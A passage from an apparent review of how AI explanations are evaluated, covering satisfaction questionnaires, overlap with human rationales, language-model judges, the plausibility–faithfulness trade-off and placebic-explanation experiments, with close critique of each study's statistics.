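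(8 × 0.71) / (1 + 7 × 0.71) = 0.95

and an alpha of 0.86 implies an average correlation nearer 0.43. Either value of alpha would be good. It matters more whose answers produced it. Hoffman and colleagues report the figure along with the specialists' judgements, before any user had rated an explanation, and they don't specify the data behind it. If it comes from the specialists, it describes how consistently they rated the importance of the statements, which is not the same as consistency in users' satisfaction.

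Later studies supply the missing evidence, with somewhat lower but acceptable values of alpha. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, got 0.746 from 196 people who used a German translation. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, got 0.74 from 20 people. But alpha only shows that answers to the different statements are correlated, which they would also be if every statement measured a general liking for the explanation.

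### Good and bad explanations of cruise control

The other check was whether good explanations scored higher on the scale than bad ones. Hoffman and colleagues chose three subjects: how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how mobile phones find directions. Experts wrote good explanations, and the researchers wrote bad ones that were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. Eight students and junior researchers from Hoffman's institute rated them. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00.

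An average of 42.75 is impossible on a scale with a maximum of 40. A misprint is unlikely, because the reported effect size of 1.5 standard deviations is consistent with the printed averages. Most likely, the volunteers used the nine-statement draft, which has a maximum of 45, although the paper describes the test as using the revised scale. On nine statements, the averages come to 4.75 and 3.33 per statement. Both are above the midpoint of 3, so the volunteers were slightly satisfied even with explanations that the researchers had written to be bad.

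The significance test contains another error. Hoffman and colleagues report an F statistic of .455 with a p-value below .08. With so few people, an F of .455 would have a p-value of about .53, while an F of 4.55 would have one just under .08, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. Even the corrected result misses the conventional threshold of .05. The difference was large, but eight people are too few to establish it firmly, and the ratings of the bad explanations varied widely.

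The bad texts also have different flaws. The one on phones vaguely explains that phones give good directions because they have accurate maps. The one on cruise control is full of unexplained parts and wrongly states that the device keeps the engine's speed constant instead of the car's. The one on hurricanes is orderly and easy to follow, but it falsely claims that computers look up earlier storms that started in the same place and choose the path that most of them took. The good hurricane text describes a mathematical model that divides the atmosphere into small regions and calculates how each affects its neighbours.

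The hurricane text comes closest to the case that matters most for faithfulness, a fluent explanation of something that does not happen. But Hoffman and colleagues don't give separate scores for it, and their analysis covers only two of the three subjects they list, so it may have been left out. The good and bad texts also differ in clarity and detail as well as truth, so the scores can't show which difference the volunteers were responding to. A better test would use two equally clear explanations of the same machine-learning model, only one of them faithful. If both received the same score, the scale would be working as designed, since it measures a feeling of understanding, but it would not help anyone choose between them.

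Newen and colleagues provide a larger comparison, this time with machine learning. Participants imagined that they ran a company and had to choose between programs that recognise handwritten digits. One group saw only each program's accuracy as a percentage. The other group also saw a map of the images that a program was uncertain about, with examples, and rated how satisfied they were with it. The researchers expected the map to be more satisfying, but the groups differed by only 0.11 points on the five-point scale. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.29, so any real advantage was probably small.

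This is a little surprising, because most of the statements are about how a program works, and a percentage only shows how often it is right. Participants' comments suggest that the map had problems of its own, including a confusing background colour. The satisfaction scores alone would not have revealed these problems. Newen and colleagues learned what to change from the open questions at the end.

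### The System Causability Scale

A second questionnaire, the System Causability Scale, comes from medicine. In *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020) distinguish causability from explainability. They use "explainability" for the technical task of highlighting the parts of a model that contributed to an output. Causability is how far an explanation gives a particular user causal understanding, with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, in a particular setting. They modelled their scale on the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire that designers have used since the 1980s to evaluate software and other products.

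It also has ten statements, which users rate from 1 to 5. The statements cover, for example, whether users understood the explanations in the context of their work, whether they could change the level of detail, whether the explanations helped them understand causality, and whether the explanations arrived soon enough. The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50. As an illustration, a doctor rated the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from seven inputs, including age, cholesterol and smoking. The ratings added up to 43, for a score of 43 / 50 = 0.86.

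That score is easy to misread as 86%, because the lowest rating is 1 rather than 0. A user who strongly disagrees with every statement still scores 10 / 50 = 0.2, and one who is neutral throughout scores 0.6. The original usability scale alternates between favourable and unfavourable statements, for example that a system is easy to use and that it is cumbersome. On the causability scale, by contrast, agreement is always favourable, so it has the same weakness that the satisfaction scale had after losing its reversed statement.

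A single doctor's ratings show how to calculate the score but can't validate it. Holzinger and colleagues said in 2020 that they were working on an evaluation study in medicine. Causability is also defined in terms of achieving causal understanding, but the scale measures whether users think they have achieved it. A doctor who learned a false cause from an explanation could strongly agree that it helped.

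Attanasio and Mortezapour tested the statements while translating the scale into Italian. Fifteen experts rated them, and the researchers used Lawshe's stricter count. They removed the statement that most people would learn to understand the explanations very quickly, which scored 0.08, far below the required 0.49. This is sensible, because users have little basis for judging how quickly other people would learn. The statement about understanding causality scored 0.55, the lowest of the nine statements kept, so the experts only weakly endorsed the idea that gives the scale its name. Five students then talked through the Italian version and had no serious trouble with it. The researchers left its reliability over time to later research.

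### What goes into a satisfaction rating

An overall rating does not show why someone is satisfied with an explanation. Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) investigated the reasons in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*. Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would change the output. In one example, a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education would have to get a bachelor's degree to earn above the average. After exclusions, the study had 196 participants, who each rated 30 such explanations for overall satisfaction and for seven separate qualities.

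The researchers then fitted an equation that predicts satisfaction from the other ratings. With rounded coefficients, it is:

satisfaction = 0.18 + 0.36 × feasibility + 0.36 × trust + 0.17 × completeness + 0.07 × consistency + 0.02 × fairness − 0.07 × understandability + 0.08 × complexity

Feasibility is whether the suggested change is realistic. Trust here means believing that the change would achieve the desired result. All the ratings run from 1 to 6 except complexity, which runs from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex). The equation accounts for about 76% of the variation in satisfaction, and a version tested on explanations it had not been fitted to accounted for about 72%. Without feasibility and trust, the figure drops to 58%, and completeness becomes the strongest predictor.

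If somebody rates an explanation 4 on every quality and finds its complexity ideal, the predicted satisfaction is 3.8. Now suppose a model relies heavily on age, and a faithful explanation shows an applicant that being ten years younger would have changed the result. If the applicant rates its feasibility 1 and gives the same ratings as above for everything else, the prediction drops to 2.7. The explanation would be less satisfying because it reveals something true and unwelcome about the model, but it would be more valuable to a regulator looking for age discrimination.

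Trust did not measure faithfulness here, although it concerns whether the change would really work. Participants had no access to a model, so they could only judge whether a degree usually leads to higher earnings, which is a belief about the world. Domnich and colleagues had also edited some of the explanations to produce a wider range of quality. Their data show what people like in an explanation, but not which explanations were faithful.

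The equation does not prove that making an explanation more feasible would make people more satisfied. The same person rated all eight qualities of each explanation, and someone who liked it overall may have rated it higher on everything. The coefficients also shouldn't be read too literally. The one for understandability is small and negative, but this does not mean that people prefer explanations they can't understand. The understandability statement covered only the phrasing, most people gave it a high rating, and it overlapped with the other qualities.

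### Do people distinguish satisfaction from trust?

Domnich and colleagues found signs of this overlap using factor analysis, a technique for finding groups of ratings that rise and fall together. Feasibility, trust, consistency, fairness and completeness all belonged mainly to one group. Complexity and understandability, in the narrow sense of clear phrasing, were largely separate from this group. The researchers conclude that people form a general impression of an explanation as good or poor instead of judging each quality by itself.

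The overlap was much stronger in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, a 2026 study of fake reviews by Sidra Naveed and three colleagues. They showed 166 people six product reviews, each with two explanations of why a system had called it fake or genuine, one written and one that highlighted words. Participants compared the two explanations on thirteen statements intended to measure six qualities. The table gives some of the correlations between those qualities, estimated after allowing for random error in the answers.

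| Pair of qualities | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction and understandability | 0.99 |
| Trust and decision support | 0.96 |
| Satisfaction and trust | 0.95 |
| Satisfaction and persuasiveness | 0.88 |
| Satisfaction and low mental effort | 0.35 |

A correlation of 0.99 means that the statements about satisfaction and understandability measured almost exactly the same thing. A common test treats two qualities as distinct only if each accounts for more of the variation in answers to its own statements than it shares with the other quality. Satisfaction accounted for 75% of the variation in answers to its own two statements, but it shared 98% of its variation with understandability. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that their measures failed this test and treat any differences between the qualities as provisional.

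They suggest a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every rating. The study design probably contributed too, because participants compared both explanations and marked which was better on each statement. Someone who clearly preferred the written version had little reason to choose it for satisfaction but not for trust. People who rate a single explanation might distinguish more between the qualities.

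Either way, the overlap means that the four ratings are closer to one preference measured four times than to four separate advantages. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour the written explanations, the scores were 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 1.04 for persuasiveness. The study also can't show that the written explanations satisfied people without persuading them, or the reverse, a distinction that matters to anyone worried about overreliance.

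One of the statements participants rated under understandability was that the explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent. Participants favoured the written explanations, which came from a language model. The model was instructed to make them convincing and trustworthy, and to use the signs people look for in fake reviews, such as contradictions and sales talk. The researchers had collected these signs in interviews with ten people. Naveed and colleagues did not test faithfulness, so the ratings show that the explanations seemed transparent, but not whether they accurately described the AI's decision-making.

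Some questionnaires measure more than a single general impression. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, combined statements from several surveys and found three groups of answers, which they interpret as transparency, usability and simulatability. Each group was internally consistent, with an alpha above 0.8. They looked for these groups after collecting the data, so other researchers need to replicate them before relying on them. Simulatability here is only a rating of how predictable a system seems, not a test of people's predictions.

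The wording of the questionnaires makes some overlap inevitable. The satisfaction scale has a statement about trust, and Hoffman and colleagues found that existing trust scales contained statements about understanding. They also point out that four statements on one popular trust scale seem to mean the same thing. Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, measure how transparent people find a technology separately from how much transparency they need. This could help interpret a low satisfaction score, since someone who never wanted an explanation and someone who wanted a much better one may both be unsatisfied.

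### Surveys of different stakeholders

Satisfaction also depends on who is answering. Abarca and colleagues gave the satisfaction scale to ten machine-learning experts and ten novices who had used DashAI, a program for building models without writing code. All of them saw the same three kinds of explanation, which showed how individual features affected a model's predictions. The median rating was 5 for usefulness and accuracy and 4 for everything else. Novices mostly agreed or strongly agreed with the scale's statements, while experts varied more in their answers and were more critical of the explanations' level of detail and completeness.

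The difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.082), and twenty people is a small sample. The difference is still plausible, because people who know what is missing are better able to call an explanation incomplete. If the difference is real, a high average rating may partly reflect how little the raters know. Abarca and colleagues also report that the explanations improved people's confidence in the system and their sense that it was predictable, but everyone in the study received explanations, so there was no comparison group.

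Domnich and colleagues similarly report that people with medical or machine-learning backgrounds rated explanations differently from others. But they tested six background characteristics, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for the number of tests.

The fullest workplace example comes from BMW. Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, worked on a system that recommends how much the company should contribute to a repair after the warranty has expired. Car makers do this voluntarily to keep customers loyal. The company's existing rules could handle only about half of some 689,000 requests, and human assessors decided the rest. A machine-learning model could imitate the assessors' decisions well, but people in the company were reluctant to use a model they couldn't inspect.

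Haas and colleagues surveyed stakeholders twice. The first survey described several kinds of explanation in words and asked which would be useful. Respondents said that all of them would be, with little difference between them, and the researchers suspect that many people had not understood how they differed. The second survey showed people concrete examples, and clearer preferences appeared. People can apparently give favorable answers in a satisfaction survey without understanding what they are being asked about.

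The second survey had 23 respondents: 11 assessors who would use the system, 6 people who build such models and 6 whose job is to scrutinise them, such as managers and auditors. They chose between four ways of showing how much each feature of a request had influenced the recommendation. About half of them, and nearly two-thirds of the assessors, preferred a written version that included some of the decision logic. Random choice would have given it a quarter of the votes. Asking was worthwhile because the researchers had expected people to prefer rules to feature importance, and had not expected them to prefer text to charts.

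The median respondent also agreed that the explanation increased their trust in the system, would lead them to follow its recommendation and would help them finish faster. Because a statistical test found no difference between the three groups, Haas and colleagues conclude that all three agree. But with groups of 11, 6 and 6 people, the test could have missed quite a large difference. The answers about trust and speed are people's own impressions, not comparisons of their behavior with and without explanations. The survey did not include the customers whose repair bills depend on the recommendations.

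Unlike most of the studies in this section, this one tested faithfulness separately. Haas and colleagues report that a technical evaluation confirmed the faithfulness and stability of their method, a version of the Shapley approach that runs the model 3,000 times for each explanation. A goodwill payment has no objectively correct amount, so assessors can't check a recommendation against the right answer. The separate test is useful because researchers can still check an explanation against the model.

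However, the two evaluations covered slightly different things. The method produces a number for each feature, while Haas and colleagues note that the text versions can only rank the features, not convey how important each one is. Suppose a car's age accounts for nearly all of a recommendation and its mileage for almost none. A text that lists age and then mileage has the order right, but an assessor could easily think both mattered. To find out whether the preferred explanation is faithful as people read it, researchers would have to test the text as well as the numbers behind it.

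Haas and colleagues warn that more trust could lead assessors to rely too much on the system's recommendations, when the company wants them to think critically. They suggest monitoring assessors' decisions once the system is in use, because assessors who almost always accept its recommendations may have stopped checking them, and those who almost always reject them may be ignoring good advice.

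## Scoring explanations by agreement with human reasons

A survey needs new participants for every explanation that a researcher wants to test. Asking people once for their own reasons is cheaper. Annotators label a set of texts and mark the words that justify each label, and a program then scores any explanation by how much its highlighted words overlap with theirs. Researchers report this score as a measure of plausibility, assuming that people find an explanation reasonable if it gives the reasons they would have given.

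### Measuring the overlap

Precision is the share of the highlighted words that annotators also marked. Recall is the share of the marked words that the explanation highlights. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low, while intersection-over-union (IoU) compares the shared words with all the words in either set:

precision = shared words / highlighted words

recall = shared words / marked words

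F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

IoU = shared words / words in either set

Suppose annotators mark "superb" and "acting" in the invented review "Orlov's new film has superb acting". Explanation A highlights "superb" and "film", so it matches one of the annotators' words. Its precision and recall are both 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.5, and its IoU is 1/3. Explanation B highlights only "Orlov's" and scores 0.

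| Explanation | F1 | IoU | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "superb", "film" | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| B: "Orlov's" | 0 | 0 | 0.52 |
| C: "superb" (second classifier) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| D: "new" | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

A scores higher than B on overlap but lower on comprehensiveness, the drop in the classifier's score when the highlighted words are removed. B and D have the same overlap score, although B identifies the word behind the prediction and D identifies nothing. C does well on both measures because the second classifier happens to rely on a word that people would choose.

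DeYoung and colleagues also use a stricter version, which counts a highlighted passage as a match only if its IoU with a marked passage is above 0.5. They then calculate F1 from the number of matches. This version ignores small differences in where a long passage begins and ends, but the same differences can stop a short passage from matching. C has an IoU of exactly 0.5, so it does not count as a match.

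Some methods give every word a score instead of selecting a few. Researchers rank the words by score and calculate precision and recall for the top word, the top two words and so on. The area under the resulting curve (AUPRC) is high if the words people marked are near the top of the ranking, and researchers don't have to choose how many words to highlight.

For images, annotators draw a box around an object or trace its outline, and researchers compare that region with the explanation's heat map. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, regard this comparison as objective for tasks such as object detection, because different groups of people would mark much the same region. They don't recommend it for complicated tasks on which groups may differ. It also suits explanations of single outputs better than explanations of a whole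 model, since people annotate one image or text at a time.

### Where the marks come from

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea of using human reasons to 2007, when Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko had annotators highlight text that supported their labels and used the highlights to train better classifiers. ERASER, the 2019 benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, turned such highlights into a standard test. Its seven datasets cover tasks such as judging film reviews, checking factual claims and working out from a medical article whether a treatment had an effect.

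The annotators' instructions influence the scores. In several of these datasets, people had marked enough evidence to justify the label but not all of it, so an explanation that highlighted another good reason would lose precision. DeYoung and colleagues collected more complete annotations for some of the test data. In another dataset, annotators judged whether a first sentence supported a second, contradicted it, or did neither. When it did neither, they could mark words only in the second sentence. An explanation that highlights a word in the first sentence of such a pair is therefore marked wrong for that word, even if the classifier relied on it.

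HateXplain applied the method to 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. Annotators marked an average of five to six words per hateful or offensive post and none in normal posts, so overlap can't be used to evaluate an explanation of why a classifier correctly labelled a post normal.

Researchers still use these measures and some of the same data. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests classifiers on HateXplain and on a collection of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. *X-MuTeST* (2026) is a newer benchmark for hate speech in several languages. The names of the measures can still be confusing. *Disagreeing Rationales* defines "IoU-F1" as 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), which always equals ordinary F1. But it reports an IoU-F1 of 0.141 and an ordinary F1 of 0.504 for the same classifier, so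 it probably used the stricter version with the 0.5 threshold.

*Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) describes human marks as "ground truth explanations" for the categories. The phrase is easy to misread because the marks explain why a text belongs in a category, not why a model put it there.

### Annotators disagree

Muscato and colleagues report an agreement of 0.49 between annotators' marks on HateXplain and 0.62 on the Brazilian data, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The average IoU between annotators on HateXplain was 0.35, equivalent to an F1 of about 0.52. Mathew and colleagues' best F1 for any model's explanations was 0.51. The two F1 scores aren't strictly comparable, because the models' explanations were compared with the annotators' combined marks, but they suggest that a model scoring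 near 0.5 may agree with annotators about as well as they agree with each other.

The usual solution is a majority vote, which can change the scores considerably. Suppose three people annotate the Orlov review, and all mark "superb" but only one marks "acting". The vote leaves just "superb", so C's F1 rises from 0.67 to 1 and A's from 0.50 to 0.67, although neither explanation has changed. Muscato and colleagues prefer to keep the disagreement by weighting each word by the share of annotators who marked it. Here, "acting" would have a weight of one third.

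They argue that some disagreement reflects real differences in perspective, and that a majority view can silence the communities that hate speech targets. They also had five people of different ages, genders and nationalities rate explanations of 40 posts on a scale from 1 to 5. One post complained about girls joining the Boy Scouts and said they should bring sandwiches "like real women". The five people rated the plausibility of its explanation 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. A plausibility score therefore depends on which stakeholders provide the reasons, and crowdworkers may not mark what a moderator or a targeted user would.

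### Language models as judges

Overlap works poorly for written reasons, which may be sensible without repeating any words from the input. Researchers increasingly ask language models to rate such explanations instead. In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) developed yes-or-no criteria for this, including whether the evidence is plausible, meaning consistent with human reasoning. They left out fidelity because it concerns the internal workings of AI models and they wanted criteria that would suit any explanation. People and six language models wrote the 26,000 explanations in their dataset to justify answers to multiple-choice questions.

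Two human experts agreed closely when they applied the criteria, scoring 0.86 and 0.88 on a measure designed for the study. Language models agreed with the experts to a similar degree, scoring 0.84 and 0.86 on the same measure. However, the models tended to put explanations in the same category, which could have inflated their agreement. A second measure, intended to correct for this, gave 0.476. Based on this second measure, the team chose GPT-4o as the closest match to the experts and had it rate another 4,140 explanations. The agreement scores cover the full set of criteria, so they don't show how well the model judges plausibility alone.

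Other comparisons also give mixed results:

- Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, had GPT-4o, Mistral and people rate explanations of a classifier that distinguishes two species of iris. They concluded that the models could give useful ratings but weren't ready to replace people.
- *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared model judges with 12 people on 24 explanations of software failures. They mostly agreed on whether an explanation gave the cause and a way to fix it, and agreed less on whether it was brief enough. The people never agreed unanimously on brevity either.

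Human and model raters can also share a bias. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), both gave higher ratings to longer explanations of recommendations, with correlations of 0.46 for people and 0.51 for models. But people slightly preferred a kind of explanation whose claims about their tastes and the recommender could not have been correct, while models preferred explanations based only on the user's history. If a developer had chosen the model judge that best matched these people, that judge would have favoured the incorrect explanations too.

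Explanations can even influence how a model judges the answers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images. It paired the same answers with different explanations and found that plausible explanations could mislead the judges. The size of the effect varied between judges and datasets.

A language model that perfectly reproduced people's ratings would be a cheap and reliable way to measure plausibility. But its ratings, like people's, would not measure faithfulness, because no one can judge faithfulness just by reading an explanation.

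### Do plausible explanations tend to be faithful?

In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) compared six explanation methods on three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, recognising the intent of a command and identifying the topic of a newsgroup post. They measured plausibility against "expert-level" reasons written by GPT-4. To check these reasons, they compared GPT-4's rankings of words in some of the reviews and commands with those of one language-technology researcher, and found correlations between 0.71 and 0.86. They did not report a similar check for the newsgroup posts.

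The table gives their faithfulness results for BERT, a language model they trained to classify the newsgroup posts. It includes GPT-4 because they also tested the words GPT-4 chose, as if those words were an explanation of the classifier.

| Source of the explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.89 | −0.06 |
| LIME | 0.69 | 0.14 |
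| GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Attention weights | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Input × gradient | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Attention rollout | 0.13 | 0.68 |

Shapley values and LIME were generally the most faithful methods. They also shared more than 60% of their four most important words with GPT-4 on the reviews and commands. Lu and Ma conclude that the two criteria can be complementary, and that researchers could design methods to satisfy both.

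The 60% overlap is not far above chance. The reviews and commands averaged only seven to nine words, so four words picked at random would match about half of GPT-4's four on average. The full rankings were also weakly correlated.

GPT-4 saw only the text and its label, yet the words it chose were more faithful than those chosen by four methods that used the classifier. The classifier must often have relied on words that a reader would also choose, and plausible explanations tend to be faithful in such cases.

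HateXplain shows a less consistent relationship. Mathew and colleagues explained each of four classifiers with both attention weights and LIME. For three classifiers, the explanation with the higher F1 also had the higher comprehensiveness. LIME had the better sufficiency for all four, but the higher F1 for only two.

The exception on comprehensiveness was a classifier trained to give high attention to the words that people marked. Its attention weights had an F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.37 for the same kind of classifier without this training, but comprehensiveness was almost the same (0.281 compared with 0.278). The training made the explanations match the human marks much more closely without making them noticeably more faithful. With BERT, training on the marks raised LIME's comprehensiveness from 0.44 to 0.50 and slightly lowered its F1, from 0.47 to 0.45.

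Muscato and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two criteria across about ten versions of their classifiers. The correlation between AUPRC and a form of comprehensiveness that uses weighted words was −0.28 on HateXplain and −0.12 on the Brazilian data. With so few versions, neither correlation can be distinguished from zero.

Experts can also reject explanations that do well on faithfulness tests. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, and used two methods to extract the passages behind its predictions. One legal expert selected passages from ten cases, knowing that the court had found a violation in each. A second expert judged whether these passages and the extracted ones supported that outcome and were sufficient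 to reach it. The extracted passages scored well on faithfulness, but the classifier's reasons differed substantially from the experts'. Ten cases are too few to estimate how common such disagreement is, but a law firm that chose explanations by their plausibility could have missed that the classifier's reasons were not those a lawyer would use.

### Changing the model instead of the explanation

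If a faithful explanation is implausible, a developer can make the explanation look better or use a model that decides differently. *EXAGREE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) takes the second approach. Many models can be almost equally accurate while relying on different features of the input. EXAGREE searches among them for one whose most important features are in the order a stakeholder wants. In the experiments, a model qualified if its loss, a measure of prediction error, was at most 5% above the original model's.

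Li and colleagues compare three rankings: the stakeholder's preferred order of features, the features' actual order of importance in the model, and the order the explanation gives. They define plausibility as the explanation's correlation with the stakeholder's ranking, and faithfulness as its correlation with the model's ranking. A correlation of 1 requires identical rankings, so if the stakeholder's and model's rankings differ, an explanation can't be both perfectly plausible and perfectly faithful.

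For example, suppose a loan officer thinks that late payments should matter most, followed by income, credit use and age:

| | Order of features | Correlation with the officer's order |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | late payments, income, credit use, age | 1 |
| Model 1 | age, late payments, income, credit use | −0.2 |
| Model 2 | late payments, credit use, income, age | 0.8 |

A developer could keep Model 1 and present the officer's order as its explanation. Plausibility would be 1, but faithfulness would be −0.2, and decisions would still depend mainly on applicants' age. If the developer switched to Model 2 and described it accurately, faithfulness would be 1 and plausibility would be 0.8, and age would matter least in both the decisions and the explanation.

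The published evidence for EXAGREE is limited because Li and colleagues simulated the stakeholders. In one test, the stakeholder's ranking came from a simple statistical model, and the original model was a neural network. They report that plausibility improved by up to 0.43, but that figure is the average advantage over several alternatives, including a random ranking. With the same explanation method for the original and selected models, plausibility improved by 0.01 to 0.19 across six datasets, with an average of 0.08.

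That test could not measure faithfulness because it treated the network's internal workings as unknown. In another test, the original model was a logistic regression, whose weights show how much each feature matters. The explanations of the selected models matched those weights better, for example 0.90 instead of 0.82 on data about people's incomes. However, the weights belonged to the original regression, so the improvement does not show that the explanations were more faithful to the selected models, the ones that would make the decisions.

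Li and colleagues acknowledge that the search may find no model that fits a stakeholder's order, and they leave tests with real people to future work. They also aim to find a separate model for each stakeholder. This could help people choose between models before deployment, but it can't give everyone a preferred explanation of a decision already made. If Model 1 refused a loan, an explanation of Model 2 would be unfaithful to that decision, however accurately it described Model 2.

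### Explanations of wrong predictions

Annotators in most benchmarks mark the words that support the correct label, so overlap with those words is especially misleading when a model is wrong. Suppose the Orlov review says "dreadful acting", and the first classifier still calls it positive because of the director's name. Annotators would mark "dreadful" and "acting" as reasons to call it negative. The faithful explanation, "Orlov's", would have an F1 of 0, while an explanation that highlighted "dreadful" would have an F1 of 0.67, even though "dreadful" makes no sense as a reason for a positive label.

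Asking annotators to justify the classifier's answer instead would not solve the problem, because that review contains no good reason to call it positive. An explanation of the classifier's answer therefore cannot be both faithful and plausible.

A model can also highlight the right words and still make a mistake. In one of Mathew and colleagues' examples, BERT gave weight to several of the words people had marked in a hateful post but classified the post as merely offensive. Measuring overlap doesn't show what the model inferred from the highlighted words.

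Low overlap does not always indicate a mistake either. Yang and colleagues warn doctors against dismissing every explanation that conflicts with what they know, since medical knowledge is incomplete and a model may have found something new. An explanation that points to a hospital's name printed on a scan and one that points to an undiscovered symptom could both score 0, and it would take a medical investigation to tell them apart.

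## Do satisfied users understand more and decide better?

An explanation is useful if it helps people understand more or make better decisions. Usefulness is a third criterion, separate from satisfaction and faithfulness. If Hoffman and colleagues' hypothesis is right, satisfaction should be a convenient sign of usefulness. Other researchers have tested this by measuring satisfaction and performance in the same experiment. Some gave one group placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but add no information. If people find these as satisfying as informative ones, developers can't use a satisfaction survey to identify which explanations are helping.

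### Reasons without information

The idea comes from an experiment led by the psychologist Ellen Langer and reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). Two experimenters approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard "because I have to make copies", which added no information, since everyone uses the machine for that. A third group heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if they had more.

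| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour | Agreed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) | 37.5% |
| Placebic | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) | 50% |
| Real | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) | 62.5% |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer's team concluded that people were following a script, agreeing because the request came with a reason and not paying attention to what the reason was. For large favours, the empty reason had no effect, and the team concluded that people start to think when agreeing takes some effort. If the same is true of AI, empty explanations would be more effective for film recommendations than for decisions about intensive care.

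The evidence from this experiment is weak for such a famous result. The effect of the empty reason rests entirely on 14 people out of 15 agreeing rather than 9. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculated that across both sizes of favour the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11, so chance could easily account for the increase. For small favours alone, the difference is just over two standard errors from zero. Gelman gives this little weight because a small study with many possible comparisons will often produce one that looks significant. Langer's team predicted the pattern and planned the comparison, which partly answers his objection, but one of the two experimenters knew what the team hoped to find.

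Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports two copying-machine studies, with 42 and 96 people, that did not reproduce it. In a third, people agreed less often when the experimenter's reason was not wanting to wait than when it was feeling really sick, so they were apparently listening to the reasons. But Folkes used different wording from the original study, and Langer's team replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

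*Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use* (Heino, Knittle and colleagues, 2018) identifies only one published direct replication, which found an effect of about two-thirds of a standard deviation after excluding 34 of 163 people. Looser replications found effects between 0.15 and 0.43. The paper also reports a trial with 280 Finnish students who had asked for text messages reminding them to wear an activity monitor. Half received messages that began with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". They wore the monitor for a median of 4,808 minutes, compared with 4,909 for the others. The reasons had little opportunity to persuade anyone, though, because the students had already agreed to wear the monitor and some may not have read the messages.

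### A salad that nobody wanted

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea with software. Thirty people who worked or studied in IT used a phone app to choose a day's meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Salad was her least favorite food, and she preferred to avoid it if that made little difference to her diet. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

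Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw placebic ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details because the algorithm required them. The last ten saw what the researchers call real explanations, which mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was.

| People out of ten who... | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed that they trusted the algorithm | 2 | 9 | 10 |
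| agreed that they understood its processing and results | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eight of the ten people given placebic explanations, which contained nothing about how the algorithm worked, felt they understood it. The real explanations did produce stronger trust. Six of the ten people who read them agreed strongly when asked about trust, compared with three in the placebic group. Because the groups were so small, the researchers sensibly describe the answers without testing them for significance.

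The placebic text may also have given participants some information. One message stated that the recommended meal, a salad, would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. This doesn't explain the calculation, but it does give a reason to choose the salad. The four people who chose it said that they wanted the best possible result for the mother. They may have believed the claim rather than responded to the fact that it was phrased as an explanation.

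The app was a mock-up with fixed recommendations and no algorithm behind it, so even the real explanations did not describe how any model worked. The experiment compares vague text with detailed text and can't show how people respond to faithful and unfaithful explanations.

Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers use placebic explanations as a baseline, much as drug trials use placebos. Without this baseline in their own study, researchers would have credited the content of the explanations with raising the number of people who trusted the system from 2 to 10, even though empty text was enough to raise it to 9.

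### Learning when to claim a pension

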